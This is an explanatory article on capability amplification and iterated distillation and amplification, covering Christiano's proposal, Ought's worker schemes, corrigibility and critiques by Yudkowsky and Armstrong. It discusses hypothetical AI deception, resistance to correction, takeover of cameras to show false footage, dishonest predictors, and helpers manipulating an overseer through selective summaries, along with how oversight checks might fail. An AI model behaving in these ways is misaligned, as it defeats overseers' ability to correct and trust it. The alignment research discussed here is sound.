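# Capability amplification: improving an AI's answers by repeated work between a person and copies of the AI

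## How a person and copies of an AI produce better answers than the AI alone

Capability amplification is a proposed way of specifying what a powerful AI system should do. A person works through a question with the help of many copies of an existing AI, taking much longer than the AI would alone. The answer they reach becomes the standard for the next AI. Developers then train a new model to give answers of that quality quickly, give the person copies of it, and repeat the process.

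The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave the idea its present name in *Capability amplification*, an essay he first posted in October 2016 and republished on the forum LessWrong in 2019. He had earlier called the process "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification", but dropped both names as too broad. In December 2014 he had already described the idea of an AI whose human supervisor consults it while judging its proposals. Most of the writing on the subject dates from the 2010s. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes it as a research programme of that decade and says he never expected its training method to work very well.

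A model learns from a signal of how well it is doing, and the programme starts from the difficulty of getting that signal for some tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the signal comes from. For a game of Go, a program can work out who won. For labelling photographs or driving a car sensibly, a person can show the right behaviour or judge the model's attempts. For designing a transit system or setting economic policy, neither works well, because a single person can't do the task or take in enough of the relevant information to judge an attempt. Waiting several years to measure economic growth would provide a signal, but the model would learn very slowly. Rewarding something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, risks producing a model that manipulates users into giving high ratings.

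When a task is too big for people, they can still split it into smaller parts and do very small parts themselves. Amplification tries to build a training signal for the whole task out of these two abilities. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of securing a large computer network. A person who could never manage every detail of the network can still split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways those attacks might interact. The same person can also judge whether one line of a log file is suspicious.

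### Salt, sugar and A⁺

Christiano gives a deliberately small example. Someone asks an AI called A whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and A replies that it doesn't know. A person then has twenty seconds to find a better answer using A.

The person first asks A how to measure solubility, and A replies that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt and how much sugar will dissolve in a litre of water, and A answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. The person compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. A could answer each of the three easier questions, although it had failed on the original question before anyone broke it up.

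Christiano writes A⁺ ("A plus") for the combined system. He calls both A and A⁺ policies, which are rules that map what a system observes, such as a question, to what it does, such as giving an answer. A⁺'s answer to a question is whatever the person has come up with, using A and any other tools, when the time limit runs out. The person may consult one copy of A or thousands, or ignore A if working from scratch is easier. Capability amplification is the task of organising this process so that A⁺ is better than A.

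Christiano defines "better" by people's preferences, without an external standard. He counts one policy as at least as good as another if people are at least as happy with it in every situation they think might arise in practice. This is easy to apply to the salt and sugar example, because a correct answer is better than no answer, but harder to apply to a question about economic policy.

The definition allows A⁺ to use far more time and computation than A. In the formal version of the problem, A takes one second to run and A⁺ may take a whole day, which is 86,400 times as long, not counting the copies running in parallel. Christiano gives two reasons why amplification is easier than building a good AI directly: A⁺ can use these extra resources, and the person starts with a slightly weaker AI. A⁺ stops responding when the day is over, so one policy can also improve on another by handling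 a longer series of observations.

The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the question about salt and sugar breaks down into two facts that A happens to know. Many questions don't break down so neatly.

### Ways to organise the copies

In the example, the person did all the coordinating. An appendix to Christiano's essay describes a series of increasingly powerful schemes in which copies of A take over that work too.

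In the simplest method, one copy of the AI reads the question and writes a hint, and a second copy answers using both the question and the hint. Together they have twice as long to think as one copy, and Christiano supposes that it can't be very hard to write a hint that is better than no hint.

A more flexible scheme puts one copy in charge as a "leader". The leader can start other copies as helpers and question them before answering. If it starts one helper and asks only "what would be a useful hint?", this is the same as the two-copy scheme. Christiano then lets the helpers start helpers of their own. He also lets messages contain pointers, which are references to other copies that the recipient can question. A short message can therefore give access to a very large amount of material.

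The most general scheme adds a large shared memory. The leader receives the question's location in this memory instead of the question itself. Any copy can write a program, run it on the contents of the memory and see the result. For example, a leader could give a helper the location of some data and ask whether it looks different from random bytes. The final answer can be the output of a program, so no copy has to read all of it.

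Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide thinking among many workers, examined the same idea with people in place of A. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a human worker H has 15 minutes for each short task, and the system may call on such workers at most *n* times to solve a problem *x*. With one call, the system can solve only what one person can solve in 15 minutes. It can use additional calls in two quite different ways.

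In iteration, the workers form a line. Each one sees the problem, the number of calls remaining and the partial answer left by the previous worker, and improves on it. With three calls the procedure is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

which one reads from the inside out: the first worker starts from a blank note with two calls to go, and the last has none left and must finish. This allows a great many steps of thinking, sketching and revising, provided that each worker can read the notes and add to them within 15 minutes.

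In recursion, the workers form a tree. A worker asked for 351 × 5019 can ask other workers for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add up their replies to get 1,761,669. Each of those workers can split its own part further. To stop the tree from growing forever, every worker has a budget of calls, gives part of it to each subquestion and gets back any calls left over.

A line of workers depends on the notes, because anything a worker understood but didn't write down is lost. A tree depends on the people near the top, because a bad split or a careless final step there spoils the answer even if everyone below has done good work. Trees also complicate the time limit. If the top worker's 15 minutes keep running while the helpers work, the entire tree has to finish within that time. If the clock stops, the top worker can keep thinking while waiting, which breaks the rule that everyone thinks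 only briefly. Ought prefers to stop the clock and bring in a new worker after each reply, who knows only what is in the notes.

Without pointers, neither arrangement can handle a list of a million items, because nobody could read it to the first worker. Pointers solve this for both people and copies of A. With them, either arrangement can in principle carry out any computation, because each worker could perform one step of a very slow computer's work. This result is weaker than it sounds, since somebody would still have to know which program to run.

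Ought's later variations mostly deal with mistakes and oversights. Workers can revise others' earlier answers, with each change passing up and down the tree. A worker can also call up the whole tree of questions and answers and ask helpers to look for problems that no one could see from inside a single task. In meta-execution, the most elaborate variation, another group of workers decides what to do next in place of the worker, examining the situation piece by piece through pointers. Christiano added a note to his essay calling meta-execution his best proposal at the time, and he regarded it as essentially a formal version of the shared-memory scheme.

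### Training a fast model to match the slow system

All of these schemes are slow, and the computation needed for trees grows very quickly. Distillation solves this by training a fast model to reproduce the answers of the slow amplified system. Iterated amplification alternates between amplification and distillation, so that each new model assists the person in the next round.

Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explains the loop using the example of a personal assistant. The first model, A[0], learns to do the job as a human assistant would. It has no abilities that the person lacks, but it runs faster and can be copied as many times as needed. The person can have one copy schedule the client's team meetings, another order lunch and a third balance the client's budget, then use the results to make better decisions than a person could alone. A new model, A[1],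 learns to reproduce what the person and the copies do together. The person then works with copies of A[1], and A[2] learns from that stronger team.

Suppose the person splits every question into five. In round one, the person asks A[0] five subquestions, and its replies stand in for the work of five people working alone. In round two, the person asks A[1] five subquestions, and each reply stands in for the work of a person with five helpers. The table shows how many human contributions a single top-level question would need if people did everything and nobody trained a model.

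| Round | Model the person consults | Subquestions at the bottom of an all-human tree | Human contributions in the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A[0] | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | A[1] | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | A[2] | 125 | 156 |

Without distillation, the total would pass twelve million by round ten. With distillation, the person in round ten still asks five questions and gets five quick replies. The saving is real only if each model has learned to match the team it was trained on. The person must also work through enough questions in every round to provide the training data.

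In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the model improves gradually rather than in separate rounds. They call the model X and write Amplifyᴴ(X) for a human expert H working with several copies of it. At first X answers at random, so the expert gets nothing useful from it and answers the easiest questions alone. X learns to copy those answers. The expert can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, and X learns those answers too. As this continues, X is always learning from a team modestly smarter than X alone. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert chooses subquestions and combines the replies. AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, improved through a similar alternation, though in Go the rules determine who has won.

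If everything goes well, X ends up approximating what an enormous team of copies of the expert would have answered, but it need not reach those answers in the same way. Training uses the tree of subquestions only to produce good answers and then discards it, so X may well learn to handle as a whole a problem that the expert could only handle by breaking it into parts.

Christiano considers what would happen if amplification were repeated forever, starting from a policy that does nothing, which he writes ∅. Amplifying it gives ∅⁺, a person working without AI help. Amplifying again gives a person who can consult ∅⁺, then a person who can consult that system, and so on. Every stage consists only of copies of one person and rules for how they interact. Under some technical assumptions, the series converges to a policy that further amplification would not change. This policy closely resembles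 what Christiano calls HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person can question perfect imitations of themselves, who can do the same, without limit. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a model trained this way would reach HCH only with infinite data, size and training time. HCH is still useful as a possible model of a person's considered judgement. It also serves as an upper bound, because if the limit of an amplification procedure cannot solve a task, no finite number of rounds can solve it either.

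### Overseer, aligned and corrigible

The person in this loop answers questions and also acts as an overseer, which means providing the answers or judgements that train the model. An overseer can be a person alone or a person with AI helpers. In Cotra's account, the same person stays throughout while the helpers change, so the overseer of A[2] is the person together with copies of A[1]. A fault in A[1] can therefore affect the training of A[2]. This means the kind of helper A[1] is matters a good deal, and Christiano uses two words for the kind he wants.

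The first is "aligned". *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The definition covers motives, not knowledge or skill. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user actually prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned, because it was trying to get what the user wanted. Learning more about the user would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise. It isn't clear what it means for an AI to be "trying" to do something, and he thinks "what the person wants" is even more troublesome.

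The other word is "corrigible", which in AI safety often means only that a system will let people switch it off. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses it much more broadly. A corrigible AI helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. An aligned AI could conceivably not be corrigible. If it took power from its user for a while to serve the user's long-term values, it would still be trying to do what the user ultimately wants, but the user could no longer correct it. Christiano came to think that his arguments about amplification should have rested on corrigibility, because a corrigible helper that is slightly wrong about what people want will still help them find and fix the error.

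## The case for defining good behaviour by repeated improvement

Christiano begins his essay by rejecting three obvious ways of telling a powerful AI what to do. Developers could train the AI to imitate people, but an imitator does no better than the people it copies. They could reward actions that people approve of, but then the AI learns to do what looks good to people, and Christiano wants systems that improve on human judgement. Or they could set a simple goal, such as minimising the chance that a bridge falls down, but nobody wants only that. An exact statement of what people do want would be extremely complicated, and much of it concerns what happens over years or decades, which is far too slow for a training signal.

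In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra describes a range of training methods from imitation to open-ended reward. At the narrow end, the AI stays close to known human behaviour, which makes it safer but limits what it can do. At the broad end, the AI tries things and is rewarded for their eventual consequences. It can discover strategies nobody had thought of, but the reward never exactly matches what people want, and the best strategy for an almost-right reward could be disastrous.

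In 2016 Christiano thought the most plausible alternative to amplification was inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI works out people's goals from how they behave. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan in December 2021, he said his main worry about this approach was that people make mistakes, so the AI has to decide which parts of their behaviour reflect their values and which reflect their limitations. No data cleanly separates the two, so the result depends on the assumptions that developers build in.

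Christiano proposes instead to define a step from one AI policy to a better one, without specifying the final one. Developers only need a procedure that turns the current AI's answer into one that people prefer, so nobody has to write down, for example, what a good economic policy is. Each round starts from the results of the previous one, so the answers don't have to stop at human level. A bad plan that would fool one unaided person is also less likely to fool a person who judges it with the help of a team of AIs. This protection depends on the quality of that help, since the person still decides which answer is better.

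### Is a better policy easier to build than a good one?

Christiano thinks so because a slightly weaker policy is already available and the amplified system is allowed to be very slow. Having the weaker policy helps less than it appears to. One reader of his essay pointed out that if people could efficiently improve any weak policy, they could start with a neural network with random weights, repeat the procedure, and solve the whole problem. The reader thought the extra time helped much more, and was fairly optimistic that a person thinking for long enough could outperform today's experts. But amplification is harder than that, because many short pieces of work have to add up to the long stretch of thinking.

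Starting from a weaker policy helps if that policy is already aligned, because the person then has assistants that are trying to help. Developers still need a way to get the first aligned assistant.

Christiano conceded that both advantages might be small. If so, he argued, researchers would have to change their idea of what makes alignment difficult. If improving an aligned policy is hard even with a day of work for every second the policy takes, then the difficulty lies in knowing what good reasoning is and how to build it out of simpler steps, and has little to do with finding efficient algorithms for intelligence.

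### Which policies can the process reach?

To measure how well an amplification procedure works, Christiano asks which policies it can eventually produce. He writes 𝒜 for the class of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. A ⪰ B means that A is at least as good as B by people's preferences. A policy C is then reachable from A if either of these holds:

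- A⁺ ⪰ C, so the amplified version of A is at least as good as C; or
- some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

The intermediate policies are needed because A⁺ is too slow to belong to 𝒜. Developers have to replace A⁺ with a fast policy that A⁺ matches or beats, and then amplify the fast policy.

Suppose people care only about how well a policy answers chemistry and law questions, with each subject marked out of ten.

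| Policy | Chemistry | Law | Fast enough to be in 𝒜? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| A⁺ | 5 | 5 | No |
| B | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| B⁺ | 7 | 8 | No |
| C | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| X | 9 | 1 | Yes |

A⁺ is at least as good as B in both subjects, so B is reachable from A. B⁺ is at least as good as C, so C is reachable from B, and therefore from A. C could not be reached from A in one step, because A⁺ scores only 5 in each subject.

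If the ordering were reversed, a policy would count as reachable when it is at least as good as A⁺. C would qualify immediately, and so would a policy with full marks in everything. The definition would be useless, because every brilliant policy would be reachable from every poor one.

Christiano also describes a chain in which each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the one before. A reader noticed that this can be weaker than requiring the amplification to be at least as good as the next policy, because some pairs of policies can't be ranked. Policy X isn't better than A⁺ overall, because it fails at law, but A⁺ isn't at least as good as X either, because it scores 5 in chemistry and X scores 9. A team that scores 5 can't show a model how to score 9, so the chain needs the stronger condition.

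Another reader pointed out that a worse policy may produce better results when amplified. Suppose a policy D scores only 3 in each subject but writes such clear notes that a team of its copies scores 9 in both. D is reachable from A, so everything its team can match is reachable too. The definition wouldn't help developers see that they should pick D over B.

Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 is reachable from ∅, the policy that does nothing. If some are not, there is an obstruction, a dividing line between weaker and stronger policies that the procedure can't cross. Formally, an obstruction splits 𝒜 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 has an amplified version at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. When some policies are unreachable, the policies reachable from ∅ form 𝓛 and the rest form 𝓗. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 can't produce one at least as good as a policy in 𝓗, because that policy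 in 𝓗 would then be reachable.

An obstruction can also be a number, L(A), that measures some quality of a policy and that amplification can't push past a certain threshold. Christiano hoped researchers would look for both procedures that reach more policies and obstructions that prove no procedure could do better, until the two met. A convincing obstruction would raise the question of whether people can even say what "good behaviour" means for the policies beyond it. He suspected that this question would lead to the most philosophically difficult part of alignment.

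He also uses Ω, his symbol for the policy that endless amplification approaches, which is closely related to HCH. Ω has a short description because it consists only of copies of one person and rules for how they interact, although no computer could run it.

This gives researchers a test that doesn't need any AI. They can take a task and try to design rules that would let copies of one person, each working briefly, complete it together. Designing those rules is easier than designing an amplification procedure that leads to Ω, so if nobody can find rules that work for the task, nobody can find such a procedure either.

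### A random function and a textbook on relativity

Christiano uses two hard cases to look for such limits. In one, a person's brain contains a random function *f*, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits as if by a separate coin toss. The only way to learn *f*'s value for a string is to read the string to the person, one bit per second, and ask for the value.

Suppose amplification is limited to one day, so *N* is 86,400 seconds. A string of 86,401 bits is then too long to read out. Splitting the string among many copies doesn't help, because the values of *f* for the two halves give no information about its value for the whole. Further rounds don't help either, because if A relies on *f* only for strings of up to *N* bits, so does A⁺, which is the same person working with A under the same one-day limit. Amplification therefore can't leave the set of policies with this limitation, so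 this is a proven obstruction.

How much this matters depends on what *f* represents. If its values are random bits, any others would do equally well. In the worst case, *f* holds information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A policy without that information could lose out to a competitor that has it.

An intermediate possibility is that *f* holds information about the person's values. Learning what someone values might take months of reflection, or even neuroscience, and no amount of intelligence would make it possible in a day. Christiano doesn't think this is a serious problem. An AI with little understanding of human values can still grasp that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control of their AIs, and don't want those AIs to fall behind competitors. It could act on this understanding at first and learn the rest later.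 One reader objected that an AI with a poor idea of what counts as terrible could do enormous damage before anyone intervened, because computers think much faster than people. Christiano accepted that such an AI would have to be very conservative or risk doing terrible things in the short term, but he didn't consider that catastrophic in the larger scheme of things.

In the other case, the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each copy of the person has one day and has never encountered calculus. Perhaps nothing could teach a newcomer general relativity in a day, which would rule out the natural approach of having at least one copy learn the theory and write it up. A great many copies would then have to explain the theory correctly together, with the understanding spread across them and no single copy having it. Christiano says only that this sounds like a hard problem.

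The textbook case is less conclusive than the random function, because nobody has proved that the copies must fail. All the information they need may be available, but people may not be able to use it in small enough pieces. Mathematical proof is encouraging because it breaks a hard problem into many simple steps, and a person can check each step without understanding the whole. It's less clear how anyone could judge step by step whether an explanation will make sense to a student. Christiano thought the most interesting obstruction was ideas slightly too complicated for any single copy. He suggested studying it with people before trying it with AI, using someone who thinks for an hour as the weak policy.

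### Why alignment might survive each round

The policy must be aligned as well as capable. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that well-meaning agents need not behave well as a group. Christiano agreed, and said his argument was never that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned".

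His argument is about optimisation, which here means searching through many possibilities for the ones that score best on some measure. He thinks AIs become misaligned because of particular pressures, such as a search for whatever earns approval that ends up finding ways to deceive the people who give it. His plan is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them into more capable ones without introducing any, and repeat.

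The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. Suppose the first model, A[0], does no harmful optimisation. Suppose also that whenever A[n] does no harmful optimisation, neither does the team of a person and copies of A[n], and neither does A[n+1], the model that learns from the team. Then no model in the series does harmful optimisation, however capable the later ones become.

The steps are meant to be small. In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. The overseer then never has to deal with an AI far more capable than any trustworthy one. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. Amplification produces a team much stronger than A, and distillation produces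 a model stronger than A but weaker than the team. The team should therefore be able to understand what the new model is doing. Thorough checks take a lot of resources, so the team makes them rarely and at random, and penalises the model severely for anything subversive.

The FAQ also explains that most of the assurance that each new model is safe is supposed to come from the team's checks on how the model reasons, and from deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Imitating a safe team mainly gets the model started, though it is commonly mistaken for the reason the model is safe. Yudkowsky thought exact imitation was the most promising part of the idea, because an exact copy of a good person would be as good as the original. Christiano replied in *Challenges* that perfect imitation would avoid many problems, but that he didn't find it plausible and wasn't relying on it. He expected imperfect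 models that "mess up all over the place", and aimed for a much less intelligent model to be less useful but no less aligned.

Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* sets out conditions that seem necessary for all this, though probably not sufficient. Together with what Christiano says in his replies to Yudkowsky, the case needs at least the following:

- Developers can build a first assistant that is useful and does no harmful optimisation.
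- A person can combine copies of an aligned assistant into a more capable team without introducing harmful optimisation.
- A fast model can learn from that team without losing its alignment. The overseer must be able to recognise when an action has a hidden harmful purpose, which Christiano calls informed oversight, and the model must not fail disastrously in rare situations.
- There is a level of general ability above which someone with enough time, memory and equally able assistants can eventually solve any problem that a more intelligent system could solve, and at least some people are above it.
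- The resulting AI can compete with AIs that other developers build without these precautions.

Christiano wrote that if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliable behaviour in rare situations was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He also thought that even an AI ten times slower than its competitors would almost certainly fail. For informed oversight, he suggested giving the stronger overseer a way to see the weaker model's thinking, for example through a second model that shares the weaker model's weights and explains its actions. The FAQ describes producing such explanations as a major open problem, along with the central step of raising an agent's capability without introducing misaligned behaviour.

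Christiano did not expect alignment alone to last through many rounds. If helpers pass a task along a hundred times, it will end up badly distorted, even if they all mean well. He wanted to preserve corrigibility, which the FAQ describes as close to alignment combined with extreme caution about whether one is really helping. A corrigible assistant asks when it isn't sure what its overseer would approve of. Christiano's intuitions were that corrigibility has a simple core that an AI could learn easily, and that a somewhat corrigible agent would want to become more so. If both are right, errors in corrigibility tend to shrink from round to round. He accepted that they might be wrong, and said he would then be far more pessimistic about the whole programme.

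### Christiano's doubts and his change of direction

Christiano was never sure that researchers could solve the problem of capability amplification. In his essay, he described it as less tractable than the other problems he had outlined and an unlikely choice for machine learning researchers. He thought it might suit people with a philosophical bent. He wrote that people might already have good enough solutions, or that the problem might turn out to be the original alignment problem restated.

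Christiano pursued iterated amplification anyway, and announced *Prize for probable problems* to pay people to find faults in it and to understand its challenges better. Wei Dai won $5,000 for a post and discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility, a property the induction is supposed to preserve, in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that making a group harder to manipulate than its members is more difficult than people might think. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* still describes him as relatively optimistic about iterated amplification. He also thought that if it failed, the problems it raised would probably matter for other approaches.

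In *My research methodology* (2021), he gave a specific account of how amplification could fail. He rejects any training method if he can tell a plausible story in which it leads to an AI that deceives people and resists correction. In his story about amplification, an AI learns how the world works by training on a huge number of videos. Training searches through many possible models of physics and selects one that predicts well. That search is far more complex than anything the finished AI can do when answering a question, so the person can't split it up and hand the pieces to copies of the AI. The person then has a model that makes valuable predictions but can't check what it represents. Refusing to use the model means losing to competitors, but relying on it risks choosing a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows people convincing false footage.

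He gave Filan a simpler example. Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by breaking the question into smaller questions. Someone has to go and look, or read a report by someone who did. Training puts many such facts into a neural network. In principle, a large group of people could study the same training data and draw their own conclusions. But amplification needs subtasks that the trained AI can perform, and an AI that knows the tower's height may not know how to find it out.

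His proposed remedy, imitative generalization, adds a search for a reference manual. An algorithm adjusts the manual until people who trust it predict the data well, much as ordinary training adjusts a network until the network predicts the data well. People then split up hard questions as before, using the manual's facts. Christiano told Filan that the idea fails if the manual is ordinary text. A network with a billion parameters may hold a simulation that takes a billion numbers to describe, and someone with all those numbers might know where every atom was but be unable to say where the people were. He was still very interested in having AIs help people judge the work of slightly better AIs, but most of his own research had moved to how an AI's concepts could translate into human ones.

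*My research methodology* puts the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of disastrous failure at 25 to 50 percent. That estimate covers any strategy, and the essay gives no separate estimate for amplification.

Christiano was by then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since moved further from the original proposal. A more recent overview of ARC's work, by a researcher there who speaks only for himself, describes a plan with no amplification step. ARC wants to follow how structure builds up inside a network during training, use that structure to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and train the network until the estimate is acceptably low. Unlike ordinary testing, this wouldn't require seeing the network fail.

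The plan still needs a standard of good behaviour to train towards. In the overview, this standard is a mathematically well-defined way of scoring what a model does, which can be slow and impractical, as Christiano had allowed A⁺ to be in 2016. The researcher thinks the best current ideas combine deferring to what the user will think later with the model's guess about what an idealised version of the user would think. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

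## The case that a group of well-meaning parts need not behave well

Yudkowsky didn't see how a person could combine aligned assistants into a more capable team that was still aligned. He gave his reasons in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, but warned that he might be criticising a straw version of the idea. Christiano replied that the difficulties were real and that he largely agreed with how Yudkowsky described them. They disagreed about how hard these would be to solve, and about whether other approaches to alignment could avoid them.

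### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about an English speaker who sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room's replies make sense in Chinese, although the person understands none of them. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person can't, and he argues that the person's good intentions, like their ignorance of Chinese, may not carry over to the whole. If the room orders a meal, the person has no say in what it orders, because they don't know that the symbols are about food.

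Christiano told Yudkowsky what an amplified team might look like before distillation. People who each live for one day would pass around each other's phone numbers, and nobody would have any idea what the whole group was doing. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that a person's good intentions can only guide what that person understands. He said even workers who are free to break the rules can't steer the group, because they can't tell whether its work serves good or evil ends.

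As a test case, Yudkowsky imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic, are clever enough to learn algebra by evening, and then disappear. Together they must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that accounts for the curvature of the error without writing out the huge table of second derivatives that describes it. He picked this method because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to use it. The workers could perhaps carry out, one symbol at a time, some program that invents the method. But they would then be like a dog trained to operate a computer, and their good intentions would not affect what the program did.

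Christiano's example of a textbook on general relativity raised the worry that the copies would fail at the task, and Yudkowsky's example adds the worry that they might succeed in a way none of them could supervise. Yudkowsky also doubted that such a team would keep getting smarter, since a Go-playing network can stop improving no matter how long it runs. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel.

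Christiano answered with his argument about avoiding harmful optimisation. He thought the real disagreement was about whether thinking can be split up, and he wanted the two of them to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and trying them. He didn't plan to use Hessian-free optimisation as a test, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

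Yudkowsky's point about composition is correct. It shows that the argument for amplification needs another premise, but not that amplification fails. Christiano supplies one, but it requires somebody to recognise harmful optimisation in a group where nobody sees the whole. The experiment he proposed would answer only part of the objection. If short-lived workers solved a hard problem together, that would show that they could split it up, but not that any of them would have noticed if the solution had been put to bad use.

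### Copies that are almost exact

Yudkowsky valued exact imitation of a good person because it would get around what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. For example, developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, and in how few moves, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. If they want a program that solves the cube and does nothing else, they have no simple test to train on. Yudkowsky thought that difficulties of this kind could plausibly add two years to a project.

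An exact copy of an honest programmer would write only what that programmer would have written. Whether an inexact copy can be trusted depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would still trust a copy that behaved just like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, but not one that was merely good enough to pass for human, because the latter could still add anything that people can't detect.

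He also argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like the master Shusaku that a scholar can't tell the difference takes more skill than beating him. An AI that could copy people exactly would therefore probably be more capable than any of them. Developers would need to control a dangerous superintelligence before they could begin the process meant to make AI safe.

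This argument doesn't refute Christiano's plan, because he wasn't relying on perfect imitation. But it rules out the easiest answer to the Rubik's Cube problem, which leaves the plan dependent on informed oversight.

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had sketched a way to get faithful imitation from untrusted AIs. Developers would train a million different predictors, so that at least one was likely to be honest, and ask a real person whenever the predictions disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated how much human work this might take. Suppose the team sends a quadrillion messages. To be able to corrupt any one of a billion of them, a dishonest predictor has to give up only about a millionth of its accuracy on the rest. A million checks against a real person would then raise the odds against it by a factor of only about 2.7, and reaching odds of a thousand to one would take about seven million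 checks. Because some of the million predictors will be lucky, Yudkowsky put the number at 14 million. Each check requires a person to think for a day, so the total is more than 38,000 years of thought.

Christiano agreed that a system running a million times slower than its competitors would be useless, but he thought that a small, fixed number of checks per dishonest predictor would probably be enough. By then he had become pessimistic about large groups of predictors anyway. So the calculation counts against a method that he had mostly given up and that amplification doesn't depend on.

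Yudkowsky ended with the conditions under which he would take a practical interest in the scheme:

- Before some other AI ends the world, developers can build AIs able to learn imperfect imitations of people, and then imperfect imitations of teams made up of those imitations.
- Both kinds of imitation reliably keep the goodness of the people they copy.
- Together, the imitations are capable enough to carry out a "pivotal act", meaning something big enough to head off the danger from other AIs, and the alignment of the parts makes the whole aligned.
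- Developers can trust one powerful AI to imitate people faithfully, or can get faithful imitation out of many untrustworthy AIs. The second option should need only about a hundred trustworthy people, and should slow the system down by a factor closer to 20 than to a million.

Christiano was stricter about speed than Yudkowsky, since he had already ruled out a tenfold slowdown. Yudkowsky's best question, about the last condition, is why developers who can already make a powerful AI imitate people faithfully wouldn't use that method to align the AI directly. Christiano answers that they don't need the method at the start, because the team from each round checks the next model. That answer depends on the claim that teams stay aligned, which Yudkowsky had already doubted.

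### Missing context and persuasive summaries

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong questioned whether it makes sense to talk about alignment being preserved, arguing that an AI is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. For example, a spam filter is harmless as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Each round of amplification gives the next model larger tasks and more options, so the good behaviour of A[n] in a small job is weak evidence of how A[n+1] will behave in a bigger one.

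Christiano told Armstrong that he meant something stronger by "aligned". An aligned model takes no unaligned actions and also judges its more powerful successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned, including when the successor judges the model after it. Armstrong accepted that this property would carry over from round to round, but he found it much less intuitive because people have to make sure that the first model has it.

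He also pointed out that helpers often can't tell whether a task is harmless. Suppose a helper is driving someone to an important meeting and a pigeon is in the road. Whether the helper may run it over depends on whether it is an ordinary city bird or the last male passenger pigeon. Telling every helper the whole context would defeat the purpose of splitting up the work.

In later rounds, the person at the top can no longer follow the work and relies on helpers to summarise it. Helpers can push the person towards almost any decision by choosing which true facts to report. A bias they all share is enough to cause this, even if they don't conspire. Armstrong describes how such a bias could develop. A person asks several helpers for a plan and stops them all as soon as one plan appeals to the person. Distillation then trains the next model to produce appealing plans quickly. After a few more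 rounds, the models could be extremely good at manipulating the person. Looking for manipulative helpers might make the problem worse, because it favours the ones that are best at seeming innocent.

Wei Dai replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility. Armstrong (2018) responded in *The limits of corrigibility* with the example of a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see all the photos, so the valet can influence the will by deciding which ones go on top. Even a representative selection may not be fair, because the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery. Armstrong concluded that an AI with this much influence has to work out what people really value, and that corrigibility adds little once it has done so.

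Christiano wanted to judge the AI by what it was trying to do. If a user asks the AI what it hopes to achieve in a conversation and it admits that it wants to change the user's mind, the user can object and the AI will stop. An AI that wanted to carry on would have to lie, and keep lying to stay consistent, which would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong answered that a manipulative valet could truthfully say it was helping the billionaire write his will. Wei Dai raised a harder case, in which the AI answers every question honestly but has a skewed understanding of moral philosophy. It could persuade the user of something false without either of them noticing. Christiano accepted this, but considered it a separate and less urgent problem.

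His test should catch a good deal of deliberate deception if users ask specific enough questions, but it doesn't help against unintentional bias. Armstrong's argument about appealing plans is his most worrying point for amplification, because the problem can arise when nobody has bad intentions and the person simply chooses the answers they like best.

### Learning to be helpful in small pieces

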